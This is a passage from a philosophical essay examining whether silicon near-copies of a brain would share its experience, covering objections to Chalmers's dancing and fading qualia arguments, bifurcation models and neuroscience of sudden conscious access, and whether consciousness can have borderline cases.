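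Memory gives one reason to doubt that either does. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that to notice a change, a system has to compare its present experience with an earlier one it remembers. They think people recall a visual experience by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced it, and here those mechanisms belong to the circuit that has just changed. So SiliBob sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as having been blue.

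They also imagine a switch that instantly replaces the whole brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. The new brain would be in exactly the same state if the old one had never existed, so it can't be experiencing a change from what the old one felt. They think the same reasoning applies when the switch replaces only the visual cortex.

This seems right about what each system experiences. But Chalmers agrees that the person would notice nothing. He objects to the idea that one attentive person's experience could change so much without that person noticing. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that one could equally see the switch as moving between two individuals, neither of whom makes a mistake, although they doubt that the notion of an individual can settle the matter. Chalmers limits each replacement to a tenth of the brain partly because, he says, if it were half,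 flipping the switch might create a new person, who would naturally notice no change.

One person plausibly survives the replacement of a tenth of the brain, since people survive operations that remove more than that. If so, the person is still wrong, but about how the apple looked a moment ago. Such a false memory is strange, but less strange than failing to notice a change while experiencing it as a change. The memory objection therefore weakens the dancing qualia argument but does not entirely remove the strangeness that the argument relies on.

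The person might notice the switching if chance affects how the circuits behave. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides supposes that brains are partly random, so the two circuits soon drift into different states. Each circuit would still behave normally, but rapid switching between them might produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. He compares this to a film made by alternating frames from two slightly different films. But two neural circuits would also drift into different states, so anything the person noticed would be due to the drift and would not show that silicon feels different. Chalmers could also require that the circuits be in matching states whenever the switch flips.

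The backup circuit raises another difficulty about exactness. Schwitzgebel remarks in passing that a brain with a spare circuit and a switch is not a functional isomorph of the same brain without them. Chalmers treats the disconnected circuit as irrelevant and says only that the person is "more or less" the same system as Bill after the switch. But he counts unexercised transitions as part of a system's organization, and the extra parts add some of these transitions. The dancing qualia argument, unlike the fading qualia argument, therefore needs the premise that adding idle parts leaves experience much as it was. Few people would deny this premise, but it is already a claim about near-isomorphs.

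### Differences too small to notice

Chalmers concedes that the argument does not rule out very mild inversions. Suppose the person sees a dark red and the silicon isomorph sees a slightly darker one. There may be nine shades between them, with nobody able to tell any shade from its neighbor. All ten stages of the replacement could then be unnoticeable, although the two ends are noticeably different. At least one of the ten stages must still actually change the experience.

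If each replacement covers one part in *n* of the brain, the argument cannot rule out a difference of up to *n*θ between isomorphs. Fewer, larger replacements lower this limit, but replacements that are too large raise doubt about whether the same person survives. Chalmers thinks replacing a quarter of the brain at once might still be acceptable, which would allow differences made up of four unnoticeable steps. He adds that color experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If surgeons could replace that whole area at once, *n* would be 1 for color, and the argument would rule out every noticeable inversion.

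He also says that a world which allowed small inversions but no large ones would be oddly arbitrary. This is not very convincing, because many quantities depend mostly on one thing and slightly on another. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends mainly on its length and very little on how wide it swings, and nobody thinks this arbitrary. Experience might likewise depend mostly on organization and slightly on material.

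Chalmers calls the possible differences too slight to be interesting. That is fair if the question is whether silicon systems can be conscious or can see red much as we do. The differences also can't build up from one material to the next, because any two isomorphs have the same organization. If a gradual replacement can connect them, the argument applies directly to that pair, and the same limit of *n*θ holds.

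But the principle of organizational invariance requires identical experiences, and the most that the dancing qualia argument could establish is

O(*x*) = O(*y*) implies *D*(E(*x*), E(*y*)) ≤ *n*θ,

where *D* is now the distance between any two experiences. This matters for continuity. Suppose that among silicon systems, experience changes by at most *K* per unit of difference in organization. Take a person and a silicon near-isomorph whose organization differs from the person's by *d*. An exact silicon copy of the person would differ from the person in experience by at most *n*θ, and from the near-isomorph by at most *Kd*. The person and the near-isomorph therefore differ by at most

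*Kd* + *n*θ.

Better engineering can make *d* arbitrarily small, but it does not change the second term. To show that the copy's experience can be made arbitrarily close to the original's, a functionalist needs some other reason to think that material makes no difference.

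## Whether experience could vanish at a sharp threshold

The fading qualia argument relies on the premise that rich experience would not vanish at a single step of a replacement. Chalmers defends this premise in one paragraph and a footnote. It also matters for near-isomorphs, because if experience could vanish at one tiny step, a copy whose organization differed only slightly from a brain's might feel nothing.

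### Arbitrary cutoffs and continuous laws

Chalmers argues against a sharp threshold partly because any cutoff would be arbitrary. Nothing would explain why experience vanished with 50 percent of the neurons left rather than 25 percent. If replacing one crucial neuron ended experience, surgeons could replace that neuron a little at a time, and a change to a few molecules would then be enough to end it. They could also make a whole field of experience disappear and return by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth.

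The blinking may be less bizarre than it sounds. Mogensen points out that ordinary experience might consist of discrete frames with gaps between them, a hypothesis with some experimental support. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we would have no experience during them. The charge of arbitrariness isn't decisive either, because a cutoff for experience would be troubling only if it had no explanation. Water's boiling point at sea level, 100°C, also looks arbitrary until someone explains it by how strongly water molecules attract one another.

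Chalmers thinks experience could not vanish at a sharp threshold, because a sudden loss would require a discontinuity in the fundamental laws. In every known fundamental law, he says, one magnitude depends continuously on another. He grants that a small change has a large effect in some systems, but argues that these effects build up from many gradual dependences, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity". There would therefore always be intermediate cases, in which experience would have faded.

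### Continuous steps and their limits

The claim about compounding is true of finite combinations. If *y* depends continuously on *x*, and *z* on *y*, then *z* depends continuously on *x*. Adding or multiplying continuous functions also gives continuous functions, so no finite chain of such steps can produce a jump.

The claim is false of limits. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and keep multiplying by *x* to get *x*², *x*³ and so on. Each power varies continuously with *x*. But as *n* grows,

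*x*ⁿ approaches 0 if *x* is less than 1, and stays at 1 if *x* = 1.

The limit therefore jumps at *x* = 1, although none of the functions converging to it does. The undiscounted bisimilarity distance also jumps, because it is the limit of distances with longer and longer horizons.

A brain has finitely many parts and runs for a finite time, so Chalmers could reply that it never reaches such a limit. But his argument depends on a faded experience occurring somewhere in the replacement series, and continuity doesn't guarantee one. The function *x*¹⁰⁰⁰ is continuous, yet a single step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0.99 takes it from 1 to about 0.00004. A replacement series also moves in steps, whether of neurons or of molecules. Continuity ensures only that some value of the underlying quantity would give a faded experience, and perhaps no system in the series has that value.

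If replacing just one of 10¹¹ neurons took experience from vivid to almost absent, its intensity would have to change about 10¹¹ times as fast as the share of neurons replaced. Such a steep dependence would be strange in a basic law, but it can easily result from a basic law that doesn't contain it.

### A model with a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that philosophers are too quick to assume that abrupt changes can come only from abrupt changes at a lower level. Often what matters about a system is the stable states in which it spends most of its time, rather than what it is doing at a given instant. A minute change at the lower level can change those states abruptly.

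Mogensen describes their example. *H* measures how vivid a person's experience is, and *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons in the brain, presumably relative to some reference level, since *L* can be negative. Vividness changes over time at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

*H* is steady when the right-hand side is 0. That is so when *H* = 0, and also when *L* + *H*² − *H*⁴ = 0, which gives

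*H*² = [1 ± √(1 + 4*L*)] / 2.

When *L* is −0.2, the positive solutions are about 0.85 and 0.53. *H* rises between these two values and falls above 0.85 or below 0.53, so 0.85 and 0 are stable states and 0.53 is the threshold between them. A person whose vividness starts above 0.53 will settle at 0.85, and one whose vividness starts below 0.53 will end up with no experience.

| *L* | Stable positive state | Threshold |
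|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | none | none |

As *L* falls, the stable state and the threshold move toward each other. They meet at *L* = −1/4, where the square root is 0 and *H* is √(1/2), or about 0.71. For any lower *L*, the number under the root is negative, so there is no positive steady state and *H* falls to 0 from any starting value. A tiny reduction in *L* below −1/4 therefore takes the settled vividness from about 0.71 to 0. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states a bifurcation.

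Undoing the reduction does not bring the experience back. If *L* returns to −0.2, *H* stays at 0, which is still a stable state, unless something pushes it above 0.53. *L* must rise above 0 before the slightest disturbance can make *H* climb to about 1. Between −1/4 and 0, whether the person has any experience depends on whether *L* entered that range from above or below. Physicists call such dependence on a system's past hysteresis.

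### Continuity in time and continuity in the settled state

Mogensen objects that *H* passes through every value on its way down rather than jumping, and that we can't say whether the descent is fast or slow without further assumptions. Only the stability of certain values of *H* changes abruptly. Since stability is arguably not a magnitude, he concludes that the example doesn't conflict with Chalmers's observation about how magnitudes depend on one another.

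He is right about change over time, but the replacement series compares systems that have slightly different values of *L* and have each had time to settle. The value at which *H* settles is a magnitude, and it jumps at *L* = −1/4. At any fixed time after the start, *H* depends continuously on *L*. The jump appears only as time goes to infinity, just as the powers of *x* produce a jump only as the exponent *n* goes to infinity. So a continuous law can make settled experience depend discontinuously on the number of neurons, without a brute discontinuity.

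The equation also partly determines how quickly experience would fade. If *L* is below −1/4 by a small amount *s*, *H* stays near 0.71 for about π/√*s* units of time, or about 314 units when *s* is 0.0001. *H* then drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in about ten units. The person would keep a fairly vivid experience for a long while after losing the crucial neuron, and then lose it quickly. But the equation doesn't fix how long a unit lasts, so Mogensen's point still holds for seconds and minutes.

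Experience still fades in this model, however. The settled vividness declines from 1 to 0.71 as *L* goes from 0 to −1/4, before the final drop. In a replacement with perfect chips, the person would report full vividness throughout. A different equation might make the early decline smaller, but the person would still pass through every fainter experience during the final drop. There might be no time to form a false judgment if the drop took a few milliseconds, but if it took an hour, the person would be like Joe, the half-replaced man whose experience has faded without his noticing.

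Mogensen also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. This objection matters less if the question is whether a sudden loss would require a break in the laws of nature, because one possible continuous law is enough to show that it would not. But Chalmers needs only the weaker premise that a sudden loss is implausible, and the mere possibility of such a law does little to undermine that premise.

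### A change of material or a change of organization

It is hard to say what *H* could be when perfect chips replace neurons. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so every pattern of activity in the brain continues as before. If *H* were the strength of such a pattern, it would never fall. *H* would have to depend on how much living tissue remains and change over time in its own way, without ever affecting what any neuron or chip does. Mogensen also finds it unclear what variable could become more or less stable as the volume of neural matter changes while functional organization stays fixed.

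The model fits changes of organization much more naturally. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes computational models in which neurons excite one another in a loop. When the connections strengthen past a threshold, a bifurcation suddenly makes self-sustaining activity possible. Connection strength is part of how the components affect one another, and so part of their organization. A silicon copy whose connections were all slightly too weak might therefore fail to sustain activity that the original brain sustains easily.

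Such a copy could have nearly the same transition probabilities as the brain and yet soon be doing something quite different. This need not mean that experience jumps while organization barely changes, because functional isomorphs must also be in corresponding states. If the copy starts in the same state as the brain, the two may have nearly the same experience at first. Later their states differ greatly, and a functionalist would expect their experiences to differ greatly too. Experience could vary continuously with the transition table and the current state taken together, even though the state a system eventually settles into does not vary continuously with its table.

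### Perceptions that switch on

Some perceptions do seem to switch on in this way. In attentional blink experiments, people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items and often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate how visible a target word had been. According to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the scale had 21 positions with labels only at the ends, which allowed intermediate answers. People still used it in an all-or-none way. When a word came soon after the first target, they either identified it as well as a word shown outside that period or did not detect it at all.

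Brain recordings give similar evidence. Dehaene's (2026) lecture slides on a related 2005 experiment show that early visual responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds, are the same whether or not people see the word. The recordings diverge suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the later responses are all-or-none.

A sharp rise in average activity doesn't establish a bifurcation, though, because a steep but gradual response would look much the same. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, distinguished the two by measuring how much responses varied from trial to trial. If a sound near the threshold of hearing sometimes triggers a strong response and sometimes none, responses should vary most at that loudness, but if the response grew gradually with loudness, there should be no such peak.

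The researchers played vowels in noise to 20 people and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In every participant, audibility ratings varied most near the threshold. The ratings clustered around 0 percent and above 50 percent. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds after a sound, the bifurcation model also fitted the brain activity better than a gradual model.

Having to answer might have caused the split, since answering means choosing between alternatives. Sergent and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while the participants did unrelated tasks. The split in brain activity remained, and it also predicted whether people would mention the sound when asked, at random moments, what was on their minds.

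A simulation by Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, suggests how the split could arise. They modeled 40 areas of a macaque's cortex and gave the primary visual area a weak input for 50 milliseconds. On some trials, activity in frontal and parietal areas rose to a high level at around 200 milliseconds and stayed there, a pattern called ignition. On other trials, it died away. The network and the input were identical across trials, so only random noise determined the outcome.

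In a simplified version with a single area, Klatzmann and colleagues found stable states at excitation levels of about 0 and 0.5, with an unstable one at about 0.2. The input temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb. If activity has passed 0.2 when the input ends, it continues to the high state. Otherwise it falls back to the low one. The equation for *H* has the same arrangement of states when *L* lies between −1/4 and 0.

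A system with two stable states is also insensitive to most small differences. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* reports that brain activity still converged on the pattern associated with conscious perception after small variations in its state before a stimulus, while large variations could send it to the pattern associated with unconscious processing. A slightly inexact copy of such a brain would presumably perceive much as the original does, except when a stimulus left it close to the threshold.

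### Intermediate ratings

Other experiments have found many intermediate experiences, so the all-or-none pattern does not hold for every way of making something hard to see. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists intermediate ratings for moving dots, faint gratings, and shapes masked by other images shown just before or after them. It also mentions a later study of words in the attentional blink that did not replicate the absence of intermediate ratings. Sergent and Dehaene themselves found such ratings when they hid words by masking.

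In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) found that how graded perception is can also depend on attention. People saw a photograph for a tenth of a second with a ring of letters over it. They identified a letter, said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point scale from "not at all clearly" to "absolutely clearly". The letter task was easy when the other letters were all Os and harder when they varied.

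The analysis covered 25 people in an experiment that varied the contrast of the scenes and 37 in one that added visual noise. Average clarity rose more gradually with picture quality when the letter task was hard. In the contrast experiment, people also chose "brief glimpse" more often when the letter task was hard, so the gradual rise did not come only from averaging trials with clear experience and trials with none. Kumar and Srinivasan take this as support for graded accounts of awareness, but not as a decisive test.

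### What reports leave open

Even a rating of "brief glimpse" is ambiguous because, as *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out, current methods cannot distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. Someone who reports a glimpse may be faintly conscious of a word or fully conscious of something blurry. The partial awareness hypothesis holds that each feature is either conscious or not, so a person may see a word's color without seeing what it says. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* argues instead that experience is graded as a whole, but researchers still dispute how to interpret such results.

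All-or-none ratings are also ambiguous, because they could reflect either a sudden change in experience or a gradual one that people can report only once the experience is strong enough. Sergent and colleagues' passive sessions make it less likely that reporting creates the split in brain activity. But those sessions don't show that activity on the weak side of the split brings no experience, because participants' answers are still the only evidence about that.

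These experiments also concern awareness of a single word, sound or picture, and a person who misses one is still conscious. General anesthesia is closer to the loss of all experience, and it shows some signs of hysteresis. Mice and fruit flies stop responding at one concentration of anesthetic and start responding again only at a lower one, an effect called neural inertia. The evidence in people is less consistent, partly because the level of a drug in the blood can differ from its level in the brain. Unresponsive patients also sometimes dream, so experience need not stop when responses do.

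In all these cases, brain activity changes along with what people report. A tiny difference in a stimulus or in background noise may decide whether someone hears a vowel, but by the time they have heard it, much of the cortex is in a different state. This is what one would expect if experience varies continuously with organization and current state, and the abrupt change is in the state.

### When the most integrated system changes

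Under integrated information theory, experience can change abruptly without any comparable change in activity, because only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious.

An example with invented figures shows how the rule works. A brain's two hemispheres each have an integration of 5 when considered alone. The whole brain has an integration of 10*c*, where *c* is the strength of the connections between the hemispheres, from 0 to 1.

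| *c* | Each hemisphere | Whole brain | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5 | 5.1 | The whole brain |
| 0.49 | 5 | 4.9 | Each hemisphere separately |

If the original brain has *c* = 0.51 and a copy has *c* = 0.49, the original has a single experience that belongs to the whole brain, while the copy has a separate experience in each hemisphere and none as a whole. Yet signals pass between the copy's hemispheres almost as they do in the original, so the copy would behave almost exactly like the original and would still describe itself as one person.

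This jump comes from the rule that only the winner is conscious, not from an infinite limit. Chalmers would presumably count this rule as a brute discontinuity of a kind found in no known fundamental law. A defender of the theory could answer that laws about experience need not resemble those of physics, though an independent reason for the rule would be better.

If the degree of integration varies continuously with the connections, its highest value cannot drop from 5 to 0 in one step. Under the rule, a system can therefore suddenly lose a rich experience only when an overlapping system with about the same level of integration takes over. In the example, the whole brain loses its experience at the moment its hemispheres gain theirs.

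That is little comfort to anyone who hopes a good enough copy will feel nearly what the original feels. Two brains on opposite sides of *c* = 0.5 can have connection strengths that differ by as little as one likes, yet the whole of one will have an experience of intensity 5 and the whole of the other will have none. At that threshold, no finite *K* can bound how fast a system's experience changes with its organization.

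## Whether it can be indeterminate that a system is conscious

In the series of mixtures that runs from a conscious brain to an inert rock, some systems may be neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious. A near-isomorph among them would be a borderline case of consciousness, much as a man with thinning hair can be a borderline case of baldness. Mogensen's objection to the fading qualia argument relies on such cases. Many philosophers think they make no sense, because a system either has some experience or has none, and even a faint experience is an experience.

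### Dim, confused and borderline

A person who wakes up groggy and unsure where he is has a muddled experience, so he is determinately conscious. In a borderline case of consciousness, as Schwitzgebel explains in *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), it would not be quite right to say either that someone is having confused experiences or that he isn't.

A reader of that blog post offered an example from eye surgery under local anesthetic. The patient heard the surgeon and the anesthesiologist talking but did not take in what they said, and the experience came and went. The reader considered this a borderline case, comparing a little patchy experience to a few hairs on a head. Schwitzgebel answered that any experience, however slight, is enough for consciousness in his sense, so only moments when it was indeterminate whether there was any experience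 would count as borderline.

An experience can also have vague contents without being a borderline case of experience. Someone can imagine a speckled hen without imagining a particular number of speckles, yet they are determinately imagining something.

Schwitzgebel's candidates for real borderline cases include snails, fetuses at some stage of development, and people going under anesthesia. A single perception might also be borderline in someone who is wide awake. Most people consciously see an image that appears for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and on standard views they do not consciously see one that appears for 30. At durations between these, they are often unsure whether anything appeared. Their uncertainty doesn't show that the perception is borderline, since people can be unsure about something that is determinate.

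### One series under three theories of vagueness

Take 101 systems from the brain–rock series, numbered from 0 (the brain) to 100 (the rock). Suppose systems 0 to 40 are determinately conscious and systems 60 to 100 are determinately not. With these invented figures, we can compare what the main theories of vagueness imply about systems 41 to 59.

Supervaluationists usually say that a word is vague because we have never decided exactly what it applies to. The meaning of "conscious" allows us to draw the line just after system 40, just before system 60, or anywhere between, and each choice is an admissible sharpening of the word. A sentence is true if every sharpening makes it true, false if every sharpening makes it false, and otherwise neither (a truth-value gap). "System 50 is conscious" is therefore neither true nor false. But "system 50 is either conscious or not conscious" is true, because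 every sharpening puts the system on one side of the line or the other.

Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If the degree falls evenly between systems 40 and 60, "system *n* is conscious" has the degree

(60 − *n*)/20,

which is 0.75 for system 45 and 0.5 for system 50. On the usual rules, a sentence and its negation have degrees that add up to 1, and an "or" sentence has the degree of its truer half. "System 50 is either conscious or not conscious" is then only half true. This theory explains well why a sorites is tempting. Each step from one system to the next loses at most 0.05 of a degree, so "if this system is conscious, so is the next" always looks nearly true, but twenty such losses take us from complete truth to complete falsehood.

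Epistemicists think the word "conscious" has a sharp boundary and that its vagueness is our unavoidable ignorance of where that boundary lies. If system 47 is the last conscious one, then system 50 is simply not conscious, though nobody could find this out.

| Sentence | Truth-value gaps | Degrees of truth | Hidden boundary after 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 30 is conscious | True | 1 | True |
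| System 45 is conscious | Neither | 0.75 | True |
| System 50 is conscious | Neither | 0.5 | False |
| System 50 is either conscious or not | True | 0.5 | True |
| Some system is the last conscious one | True | 0.5 | True |

Whether consciousness comes in degrees is a separate question from whether the claim that a system is conscious can be partly true. In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense but denies that statements about who is conscious can be more or less true.

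If a word is vague because its meaning is undecided, people could remove the vagueness by deciding what it means. A tax office can stipulate who counts as a child, and nobody objects on metaphysical grounds. But Chalmers has protested that we cannot define a mouse's experience into or out of existence. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) defends a limited role for stipulation, in which different groups of scientists fix the reference of "conscious" differently to suit their empirical interests. This could make research tidier, but it would not reassure someone whose brain was about to become system 50, because deciding what a word means does not change the system.

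### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel argues that there are borderline cases of consciousness by ruling out three alternatives: that nothing is conscious, that everything is, and that a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest. He calls the choice among these four options a quadrilemma, and he does not dismiss the first two merely because they sound absurd.

Panpsychists, who hold that even electrons have experience, still have to say which collections of particles are conscious. If every collection is conscious, however scattered, then the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has more than 10⁷⁹ digits. If only some collections are conscious, the boundary between those and the rest is either sharp or vague. So panpsychism about electrons doesn't settle whether a replica as a whole has an experience of its own.

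Eliminativists say that nothing is conscious, because the philosophers' concept of consciousness contains false assumptions. Schwitzgebel asks them to consider whatever scientifically respectable property waking people have and stones lack. That property also has either a sharp boundary or a vague one. Eliminativists can easily accept a vague one, since they may reject the assumption that experience must be fully on or fully off.

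Schwitzgebel argues mainly against a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. Leading theories base consciousness on things that come in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares a piece of information or how flexibly an animal learns. Being conscious then means having enough of the relevant property, and nothing in the theories determines exactly how much is enough.

But a graded basis does not always produce vagueness. Speed comes in degrees, yet "has a speed greater than zero" is precise. Simon thinks "conscious" is precise in the same way and applies to anything with more than zero of some quantity. A functionalist could agree and say that a system is conscious if it has any of the relevant organization at all. In the series of mixtures, every system except the rock has some chance at each step of doing what the brain would do. Systems 0 to 99 would therefore all be conscious,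 and the line would fall between system 99 and the rock, the only place where it would not be arbitrary.

Schwitzgebel uses the name "Luminous Penny View" for the idea that consciousness starts with a tiny but definite amount, because having one penny is sharply different from having none. He argues that its defenders must either attribute consciousness to extremely simple systems, which brings them close to panpsychism, or accept that some fairly complex animal has almost no experience. The second option seems implausible for a lizard, which has good eyesight and so, if it sees anything consciously, presumably sees more than a gray dot.

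The lizard is less of a problem if detail and intensity can vary independently, since its experience could then be detailed but extremely faint. The drift toward panpsychism is harder to avoid, because anyone who holds that intensity reaches zero at system 50 rather than at the rock has to explain why it reaches zero at that point.

A good deal of experience might instead appear all at once at a sharp line, as when water freezes. But freezing changes many of water's properties together, and Schwitzgebel finds no such general pattern for consciousness. People report dreams from more than one stage of sleep, some are apparently conscious under general anesthesia, and the abilities of different animals form a near-continuum. One could reply that consciousness switches on sharply while memory, attention and behavior hardly change, but then it would have almost no effect on anything, and the usual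 evidence for it would be useless.

The sudden rises in brain activity that Sergent and colleagues recorded do not show that consciousness has a sharp boundary. Schwitzgebel accepts that such transitions may be typical, but a transition that takes a few milliseconds has intermediate states, and borderline consciousness could occur in those. Excluding it altogether requires a boundary with no thickness. Integrated information theory supplies one, because its rule that only the most integrated system is conscious contains no vague terms. But the theory has the drawback that Schwitzgebel describes, since a whole brain could lose its experience while its behavior stayed almost the same.

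### The case for sharpness

Schwitzgebel's argument by elimination fails if borderline consciousness is also impossible. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have developed the main arguments that it is impossible, and both start from what we can conceive.

Antony's *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving borderline cases of anything, and concludes that "conscious state" cannot meet them all. In Chin's slightly simplified reconstruction, the central requirement is that clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases have some properties in common. For example, when we picture a series of increasingly bald men, they all have heads and some quantity of hair, which decreases gradually from one man to the next.

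Antony can find no property that is to consciousness what hair is to baldness. Having qualia or a point of view doesn't qualify, because anything that has these is conscious, so things that clearly aren't conscious cannot have them. Intensity doesn't qualify either, since even the faintest experience is an experience. Neural and functional properties can vary gradually, but Antony excludes them because our ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism, dualism (on which mind and matter are distinct) and idealism (on which everything is fundamentally mental). He thinks that building physical properties into the concept would destroy this neutrality.

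Chin replies that one can imagine a series of creatures whose functional organization changes gradually without first deciding that materialism is true. Many dualists agree that conscious states have neural properties and deny only that these are their only properties. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a body and soul together could have a functional organization. Chin's reply seems right, and the brain–rock mixtures are such a series. But imagining the series does not show that any system in it is borderline conscious, because someone could go through all 101 systems and still suppose that experience stops abruptly at one of them.

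Simon's argument turns on that last possibility. He holds that for every borderline case there is a positive characterization, a description that shows competent speakers what makes it borderline. "Five feet ten inches" does this for "tall" among ordinary European men. It does more than state that the man is a borderline case, because anyone who knows the height and has mastered the word can see why he is one. The argument then goes as follows:

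1. Every borderline case has a positive characterization.
2. We can conceive of zombies, creatures physically like us that have no experience. So no purely physical or structural description, even together with complete mastery of the word "conscious", rules out that the thing described is determinately a zombie.
3. A positive characterization of borderline consciousness would have to rule this out, because a borderline conscious creature is not determinately a zombie.
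4. So no physical or structural description is a positive characterization of borderline consciousness.
5. The other descriptions that philosophers have proposed fail as well.
6. So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

Step 5 concerns examples such as gradually falling asleep. Simon says that we are tempted to see vagueness in them, but that they are equally compatible with a sharp cutoff we cannot detect. Other descriptions raise the same problem. For example, if it is indeterminate whether someone feels pain or nothing, we need a characterization of borderline pain, which is no easier to find.

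Some functionalists would reject step 2 and say that a full description of a brain's organization rules out zombies. Those who follow Chalmers cannot give this reply, because he grants that an unconscious duplicate is conceivable.

Step 1 is easier to doubt. In 1750, nobody who used the word "alive" could have explained why a virus is a borderline case, but viruses were already borderline cases. Simon allows that the norms for using "conscious" may likewise have features we do not yet understand, and that new concepts, perhaps of the intrinsic nature of matter, might reveal borderline cases. He also limits his conclusion to vagueness and leaves open whether "conscious" could be indeterminate in some other way.

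### What sharpness costs

Michael Tye once defended the view that consciousness can be vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). Tye's example was a person who listens through headphones to quieter and quieter sounds until it is unclear whether he is hearing anything. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye gives up this example. He now says that the listener is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence, so only the content of the experience changes.

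Tye's book presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on complex physical states, it must be vague, because those states are vague. But he cannot conceive of a borderline case, so he concludes that it must be sharp. To resolve the paradox, he posits a basic property, consciousness*, that belongs to the smallest constituents of matter and has no content. It passes from a creature's particles to its mental states when the particles form representations that are "poised" to guide action and deliberation. A rock's particles are conscious*, but the rock is not, just as a play can have elegant acts without being elegant.

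This solution requires Tye to accept a form of panpsychism and add a fundamental property to nature. Those are large commitments, and it is doubtful that they resolve the paradox. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a representation is poised. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the transfer of consciousness* is always sharp. If so, some borderline arrangements of particles receive it while others very like them do not, which is the same arbitrariness for which Tye criticizes physicalists. Schwitzgebel reads him as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right arrangement. On that reading, it can also be indeterminate whether the animal is conscious, so the paradox returns.

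Philip Goff reaches panpsychism by a similar route, starting from property dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical but linked to it by laws. If "conscious" is sharp and only some large objects are conscious, these laws must be so exact that slightly adjusting one particle could decide whether an object has experience. Goff finds this deeply implausible and concludes that the property dualist should count all large objects as conscious. The laws could instead be vague, but Perkins argues that strong versions of dualism cannot allow borderline consciousness. So this problem is especially serious for functionalists who, like Chalmers, treat the link between organization and experience as a basic law.

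### Demanding to imagine a borderline case

All these arguments for sharpness draw on our failure to conceive of borderline consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks the failure is real but that we should have expected it. When we try to imagine a borderline conscious snail, we ask what being the snail is like. Any answer describes an experience, which makes the snail determinately conscious, and if we give no answer, we picture a blank. The question is incoherent because there is not determinately anything it is like to be in a borderline state. Schwitzgebel compares asking it to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only the determinately bald.

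The Notre Dame review, however, draws on Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a conscious state from the inside, by putting ourselves into a similar state, and imagining it from the outside. An accurate attempt to imagine borderline consciousness from the inside would itself be only borderline conscious, so it could never give us a clear example. From the outside, we can easily imagine a creature whose mental representations are borderline cases of being poised to guide action. If consciousness consists in having representations that are poised to guide action, this creature is a borderline case of consciousness.

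Geoffrey Hall defends the possibility of borderline consciousness in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022). According to Schwitzgebel, Hall answers Antony and Simon mainly through the logic of vagueness and its relation to knowledge. According to the Notre Dame review, he explores how vagueness in consciousness might prevent definite knowledge of borderline cases. One possible reason is that you can know something only if it is true, so if it is indeterminate whether you are having an experience, it is also indeterminate whether you know that you are. You might be in such a state every night and never be able to cite it as a definite example of borderline consciousness.

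Another objection is that clear cases of a vague property usually differ in how close they are to the borderline. A bald man with a little hair is closer to not being bald than one with less, but no conscious state seems closer than another to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague words don't work this way. Cars, buses and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, although a motor home without its wheels is a borderline case. He also suggests that less vivid or less widely shared states might be nearer the borderline, but prefers not to rely on this.

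These replies explain why we would fail to imagine borderline cases of consciousness even if there were some. The failure is poor evidence for either side, since we would also fail if there were none. The positive case for borderline consciousness therefore rests on problems with the other options, and above all on the fact that whatever consciousness depends on comes in degrees.

### Vagueness in the organization itself

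A functionalist has particular reason to expect borderline cases, because it can be vague whether a system has a given organization at all.

One source of indeterminacy is how physical states are grouped into computational ones. The copy of the three-part ring whose component C rises only to 2.2 volts is faulty if the cutoff is 2.5 volts and correct if it is 2. Some fact about the hardware, such as the voltage at which its switches trip, may favor one cutoff, but that voltage is not exact. If several cutoffs fit the facts equally well, a supervaluationist will say it is neither true nor false that the device implements the ring.

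Tolerance for error is another source of vagueness, since the "most" in Chalmers's allowance for occasional wrong transitions has no precise threshold. The required grain is also vague, because it depends on what counts as a behavioral capacity, and it is unclear whether the exact timing of a blink counts as one.

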